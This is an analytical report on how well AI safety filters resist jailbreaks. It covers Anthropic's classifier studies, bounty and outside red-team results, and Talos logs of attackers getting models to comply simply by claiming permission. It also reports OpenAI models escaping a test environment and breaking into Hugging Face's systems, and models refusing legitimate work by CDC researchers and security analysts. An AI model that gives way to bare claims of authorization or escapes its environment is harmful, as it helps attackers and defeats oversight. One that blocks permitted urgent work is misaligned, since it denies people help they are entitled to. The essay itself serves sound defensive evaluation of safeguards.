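Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, which is a weaker motive than actually wanting a weapon.

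The main weakness of this result is that the filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that strict ought to be hard to get past, but it would refuse too many ordinary prompts for an insurer to use it on a website.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With safety training but no filters, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The replay is a fixed test, but a hard one, because people wrote the prompts to beat these filters.

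One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let attackers read up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. An operator can make the same kind of mistake when connecting a guardrail to an application, and testing the guardrail alone would not reveal it.

### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a second system from smaller classifier models, with a longer list of allowed content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak prompts made with techniques they had left out of the training examples. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

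In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so the burden on students and chemists is heavier than the average suggests.

The best figures come from two different systems, so together they don't describe either one. The first system withstood thousands of hours of testing by people but refused 44% of traffic. The second refused very little, but the paper reports only automated tests of it.

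In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the filters to the public for a week, with eight levels to pass. Four participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Covering more dangers in the constitution probably increases refusals too. Classifiers built with the improved method and the bounty programme's broader constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of real traffic. That is more than four times the increase in refusals for chemical weapons alone, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

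### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports three changes. The new classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had learned to exploit filters that judged the two separately. A first stage that needs little computation screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity.

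Testers attacked a system at each step, using eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack is a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries sent | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
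| Answers read in context | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. If the previous generation added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the first paper, the final version adds less than 1%.

The final version's refusal rate is 0.05%, down from 0.073% for the previous generation. On 100,000 prompts a day, that means 50 refusals instead of 73. Cunningham and colleagues report both figures but compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, which makes the improvement look larger. Both the 0.05% and the 0.073% are tiny next to the false block rates of general guardrails, and they presumably include some correct refusals. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter only logged its decisions on real traffic.

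It is unclear whether the final version is also stronger than the two designs before it. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, when between one and two would be expected at the two-stage system's rate. Even at the previous generation's rate, testers would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. Across the three newer systems, they found eight serious weaknesses in about a million queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the new approach works. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way.

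The time testers needed also suggests that the later filters were harder to break. Against the previous generation, testers found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against the system that read answers in context, they found one such attack, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

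A two-stage filter could share a weakness of Bayoumi and colleagues' gated design, in which a quick check cleared many of the prompts that went on to succeed. Anthropic reduces this risk by making the first stage, a probe, deliberately oversensitive. The probe sends about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, roughly a hundred times what the system finally refuses. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't turn a user away. The probe and the second-stage classifier also agree less than two ordinary classifiers do, so each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

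An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation of filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when it fails to block an attack, though a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

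### What outside testers have found

The AI Security Institute tests safeguards in partnership with the companies that build them. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It compared two models released six months apart. A method that was already public broke the weaker model's safeguards, while the stronger model required a new and complex attack. The institute does not name either model, so the hours it reports can't be attributed to any particular filter.

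Protection also varied widely within a single model. An expert needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one for another kind of harmful request. This comparison comes closest to showing what specialised tuning adds, because the model and the company were the same. A strong result on biological weapons therefore does not show how well the same model handles fraud.

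The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship. Differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work (Davies, 2025), attributes the gains in safeguards to engineering effort. A company therefore can't expect to solve its guardrail problem just by switching to a newer model.

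Expert hours are useful because they measure the effort an attack takes, which a success rate on a list of prompts does not. The 1,736 hours in Anthropic's programme are the combined work of many people, most of whom may have had little chance of succeeding, so a specialist would not necessarily need that long. The institute's seven hours are one specialist's time, and a beginner would probably need more.

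Hours also measure only how long the first discovery takes, and once someone has published the method, others need only a few minutes. Automation could also reduce the effort of discovery. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating that would cover some of what hours leave out. It would grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

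*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under their own conditions, but others still might, since Anthropic's two-stage filter also resisted attacks in its bounty programme before outside experts beat it.

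The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the reported chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 44% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards on Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance on GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates reflect the model's own refusals as well as its filters.

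### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic itself has since judged its filters inadequate for its next models. In November 2026 its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

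The pause is separate from another delay announced in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The length of the release pause depends instead on how quickly the filters improve.

A filter that works as well as before can still fall below the standard, because each harmful prompt it misses can do more damage with a more capable model.

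The quoted passage contains no miss rates and does not specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers handle badly. It may refer to hacking as much as to weapons. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, but delaying a product costs a company money, which makes the statement more credible than a promise would be. An operator with far fewer resources should not expect threshold adjustments to solve a problem that has delayed Anthropic's releases.

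### What an ordinary company can copy

These filters succeed largely because of their subject. Hardly any users of a general chatbot need to know how to purify a restricted chemical, so a filter can be strict about it and disturb few people. An equally strict version of the insurer's fraud rule would disturb far more, because honest customers ask about dents, claims and adjusters all day. Its false blocks would fall mostly on those customers, much as Anthropic's fall disproportionately on people with chemistry questions.

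Weapons filters also have an advantage because an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The customer who wants to pass off an old dent as new damage needs only one useful answer, and would get it 60% of the time against the same filter. A bounty result that counts only universal jailbreaks would therefore make a fraud filter look far safer than it is.

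A lack of training data is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming and used them only to test and compare designs. An insurer may have only a few dozen confirmed fraud attempts. It can copy their method on a small scale by writing down what is allowed as well as what is forbidden and having a language model generate examples of both. The result would be uncertain, since generated examples worked well for JPMorgan Chase's prompt injection filter but poorly for its filter for off-topic questions.

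Most customers can't use some of this technology. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies normally don't have when they use a model through a cloud service. An operator running an open model on its own servers could train a probe. Cloud vendors' output filters are easier to get, but they are general classifiers, not trained on thousands of attacks aimed at the operator's particular danger.

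Banning accounts requires less expertise. Testers in the first bounty programme could carry on after being blocked, and Sharma and colleagues counted them as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In the later study, testers of the previous-generation system sent about 53,000 queries for every serious weakness they found. An attacker who loses an account after a few blocked prompts would find it hard to send that many. But the insurer has to build bans into its own application, and a website open to anonymous visitors has no accounts to suspend. Bans also make false blocks more harmful, since a widow with three questions about suicide clauses could lose access.

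For the gravest dangers, the choice of model probably matters more than anything the insurer can adjust. If the provider's filters cover business customers, an assistant built on a well-protected model is protected by them from the first day. FAR.AI's results suggest that one leading model's protections can be bypassed for less than $300 while another's do not give way at all. Adding a general guardrail with a strict violence threshold is unlikely to make up that difference. The provider's weapons filter does not address false claims.

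Expert testing is the part of the method that an ordinary company can most easily adapt. The insurer could give five people who know insurance fraud a day each to attack its assistant at the default settings, and give five others of similar skill a day each with the tuned version. The groups should be separate because people who have beaten one version will know how to approach the other. If the first group typically gets help with a false claim in 10 minutes and the second in three hours, the tuning has made an attack take about 18 times as long. If both take 10 minutes, the insurer has learned in 80 hours of testing that its new rules stop only the wordings it had thought of.

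## What records of real use and reported incidents show

Records of real use show what attackers tried, which can include attacks that test designers did not think of. In logs that Cisco analysed in 2026, an unverified claim of permission was often enough to get a model's help. But neither logs nor incident reports give a miss rate, and most concern the safeguards that AI developers build into their own products rather than a guardrail that another company tuned for one application.

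### Prompts from attackers' own machines

Programs that use a language model to write and run software, such as Claude Code and Cursor, can leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer. Some hackers accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied them. Talos' *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) describes people who used AI to write malware, expand criminal operations and look for weaknesses in other people's systems.

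Talos found that users got past the models' safeguards without sophisticated tricks. It reports that "most of the time" the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. That could mean that most such claims worked, or that most successful attempts relied on such a claim. Talos calls its material "a significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs or the share of requests that succeeded, so its finding can't be compared with benchmark miss rates.

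In individual cases, a claim with little detail could be enough to make the model drop an objection. One user wanted to send email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the sender and called the plan close to phishing. It withdrew the objection when the user replied that the recipients were former members of the service, although the names of the address lists suggested that the lists came from other companies.

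In another case, a user with little programming knowledge was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs to do it with. The model eventually began to refuse and kept refusing, but it had already written the basic tool.

A third user switched to a model without safeguards after a refusal, and that model did the work. Similarly, an insurer's customer could ask another chatbot if the insurer's assistant won't help word a false claim. The insurer's fraud rule would then reduce the harmful prompts reaching its own model without necessarily preventing the fraud. Switching chatbots doesn't get around a rule that protects customer records or payments, because other chatbots have no access to either.

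The models refused some dangerous requests. One declined to create a form for stealing passwords and wouldn't run an exploit against a working website without written authorisation. In other conversations with the same user, the model needed only a brief claim that the user owned the site before it tried about 1.9 million passwords. None produced a successful login, so requests that the model carried out in full did not always cause harm.

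Talos also found logs from what appears to be a legitimate researcher looking for security flaws under a bug bounty programme. The model helped document more than 40 findings. Much of this work looks the same as a criminal's, so a stricter filter threshold would tend to block both. The researcher has permission from the system's owner and the criminal doesn't, but a filter can't verify that from the user's word alone. The insurer has the same problem with anyone who claims to be a fraud investigator.

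### Which attackers leave logs behind

Attackers who get past a model's safeguards are probably more likely to leave logs that researchers can find, because they keep working on their projects and run more servers. Suppose 1,000 attackers try a model whose safeguards stop 800 of them. If 1% of those who fail and 10% of those who succeed later expose their logs, researchers will find 8 logs from failures and 20 from successes. Successful attackers would then account for 71% of the logs but only 20% of all attackers.

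The collection may also underrepresent the most capable attackers, since it comes from people careless enough to expose their own files. The people in it may have used simple claims because they knew no other methods or because simple claims were enough. The collection would also leave out anyone who gave up after one refusal on a company's website.

The logs come mostly from coding tools, where the model's own refusals were the main obstacle. Talos doesn't report any case in which an operator had added a guardrail with its own categories, thresholds and rules. Cisco also sells such a guardrail, the one that did best in ML6's Dutch test, so it benefits if companies conclude that built-in safeguards are not enough. The logs are good evidence that real attackers often start with simple attempts, which an operator can easily include in its own tests. They don't show how many of those attackers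 a tuned guardrail would have stopped.

### Five turns on biological weapons

Another Cisco team tested consumer chatbots protected by their makers' own safeguards. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the team had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarises the report but doesn't give the number of conversations tried or the number that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often a short conversation gets past the safeguards.

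The Next Web also gives attack success rates of 8% to 88% for 15 models, under a headline about biological weapons. Those figures match an earlier Cisco study of many kinds of harm, which Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, describe. They sent each of 15 models 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. Three of the models illustrate the difference:

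| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

By contrast, attacks on all three Amazon models in the study succeeded less often in conversation than with single prompts. For Nova Lite, the success rate was 35 percentage points lower. An attacker with more chances should not do worse at the same task, so the two tests probably used requests of different difficulty. The gap between the two rates is therefore a poor measure of how much persistence alone helps an attacker.

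In the study, the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in conversation was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on than off. This matters to operators who can't change a provider's safeguards. They might overlook the setting because it isn't part of a guardrail, but it made a larger difference than many of the threshold changes that researchers have tested.

Conley and Chang warn that their figures do not describe finished products with content filters, so the 88% should not be read as a success rate for biological weapons or as a guardrail's miss rate.

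### What real users asked

The *Journal* also reported that hundreds of real users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

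These accounts are better evidence than a test that people really send such prompts and that some get through, but they are weak evidence of how many do. Pearl notes that the *Journal* does not fully explain how the questions were detected. If OpenAI's monitoring found them, better monitoring would have raised the count without any change in what users asked. The accounts also omit how many similar questions ChatGPT refused, which is needed to calculate a miss rate.

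Published cases from Anthropic have the same limitation. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These are the cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they could be nearly all such cases or a small fraction.

### Covert tests of consumer chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested four widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving explosives and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, to the public in November. Each chatbot took under 12 hours to produce plans that GAO judged feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini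 and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

GAO's testers did not work for a company selling guardrails, so this test is more credible than many others. Its four successes do not give a success rate for individual prompts, because a tester can send many prompts in 12 hours. The test also does not rank the chatbots, because GAO tested each on only one scenario and labels them only as Platforms A to D in its results. The test does give an upper limit on the effort a determined person needed to succeed.

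In late 2025, testers posed as people planning violent attacks and found large differences between ten chatbots. Overall, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of their replies, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies, while the average was 12%. The choice of model therefore matters for violence as well as for weapons, although newer versions may behave differently.

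A test of teenagers' ChatGPT accounts is more relevant to tuning, because OpenAI offers parental controls for them. Researchers from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers. When they disguised their risky prompts, the share of harmful replies rose to 82%, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Alerts to parents did not consistently identify the risky conversations.

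The 82% figure shows that protection for a particular group of users can fail badly when the wording changes. But to measure how much the protection helped, the researchers would need to send the same prompts to adult accounts and compare the results. The protection might have stopped many direct requests from real teenagers, most of whom would not disguise what they were asking.

### A fix that small changes defeated

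In 2026 the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce graphic violent and sexual images. OpenAI then added safeguards to block such requests, but Mindgard's researchers said small changes to the prompt still got around them. This account comes from TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (June 2026), which is based on BBC reporting.

Mindgard had published a separate technique earlier that year, in February, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then altered the prompt and again obtained images that should have been blocked, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it filters requests before ChatGPT makes an image and uses a model to check the image before the user sees it. Neither layer stopped Mindgard's prompt in the later case.

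These reports resemble the *ChannelGuard* results, in which lists of blocked phrases stopped known attacks but almost none with new wording. The resemblance may be superficial, because the accounts omit how OpenAI's fixes worked. They also omit how many altered prompts failed before one succeeded. A fix that raised the number of attempts Mindgard needed from one to 30 would be useful against most people but insufficient against a professional, while a fix that failed at the first small change would be nearly useless. Mindgard finds such weaknesses for a living, so its success is weak evidence of an ordinary user's chances.

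An operator that adds a rule after an incident should check that the original prompt no longer works and count how many attempts a tester needs to get the same harmful result with new wording.

### False blocks in real use

Strict safeguards have also blocked urgent, legitimate work. The Next Web reports that during a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, in effect weighing false blocks against missed harmful prompts.

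A low false block rate can be misleading, as the CDC case shows. A filter for biological weapons may block very few of a chatbot's users, as Anthropic's weapons filters do, and still block the people for whom a delay is most harmful. An operator that knows it serves such people can count their false blocks separately.

Security staff have had similar trouble. Cisco Talos recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's main cloud model then refused to analyse forensic data from the breach. Cisco Talos calls the growing number of such refusals a "safety penalty" in *The story behind the intelligence*. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, it argues that each organisation should be able to choose the guardrails that work for it.

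Talos has criticised built-in safeguards both for letting criminals get help and for refusing to help defenders. These complaints are compatible because criminals and defenders send many of the same requests, so a general safeguard loose enough for defenders will often let criminals through too. If organisations could choose their own guardrails, a security company could set looser ones than an insurer, but the model itself could still refuse. To get around those refusals, the operator would need a different model or special access from the provider.

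There is less evidence about how stricter filters affect ordinary users. After Google updated its Gemini app in late August 2026, users complained that it now blocked harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. In later Play Store reviews, the app averaged 3.86 stars, down from 4.66, according to *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog that collects criticism of AI.

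The drop suggests that many users disliked something about the update, but it does not measure the false block rate. Angry users are more likely to leave reviews, and they may have disliked other changes too. Google's release notes did not mention a stricter filter, so that explanation is inferred from users' complaints. A red-team report posted on Google's developer forum argued that the filters also missed explicit images. If both complaints are right, changing the threshold alone would not solve the problem.

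### Numbers that would answer the question

A large collection of real outputs may not be enough to measure how often a safeguard fails. Malwarebytes reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics gathered 20,000 images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and found explicit content in 53% of them. Refused requests produced no image, so the share of explicit requests that Grok refused can't be calculated from these images. AI Forensics also collected 50,000 public posts asking Grok for images, but calculating a refusal rate would require matching each request to its result.

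The logs and incidents described above include no block rates or false block rates from an ordinary company's live traffic. Operators can better measure their own filters because they have records of both blocked and passed prompts. The logs and incidents also don't show how many companies change their guardrail's default settings or test the result, which would take a survey of companies to find out.

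A block rate alone would not be enough. If the base rate is $\pi$, the miss rate is $m$ and the false block rate is $f$, the share of all prompts that a filter blocks is

$$b = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

If 1% of prompts are malicious, and a filter misses 20% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate prompts, it blocks 1.8% of traffic. Suppose the share of traffic blocked rises to 2.6% the following month. Malicious prompts may have doubled to 2% of traffic with the filter's error rates unchanged, so the filter is stopping twice as many of them. Or the false block rate may have risen to 1.8% while the number of attacks stayed the same, so the filter is only turning away more customers.

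A reviewer could easily tell the two cases apart by reading a random sample of 200 blocked prompts, because about 62% would be malicious in the first case and about 31% in the second. This would take about a day of work and would not affect customers.

Misses are harder to count because they are scattered among prompts that passed. An operator can find some by reviewing complaints, suspicious claims and the other conversations of users the filter has blocked. The insurer might discover, for example, that someone with a rejected claim had asked its assistant about old dents the week before. These reviews provide good examples for a new rule, but they are more likely to find misses that later caused trouble. Estimating the miss rate still requires a large random sample of the prompts that passed.
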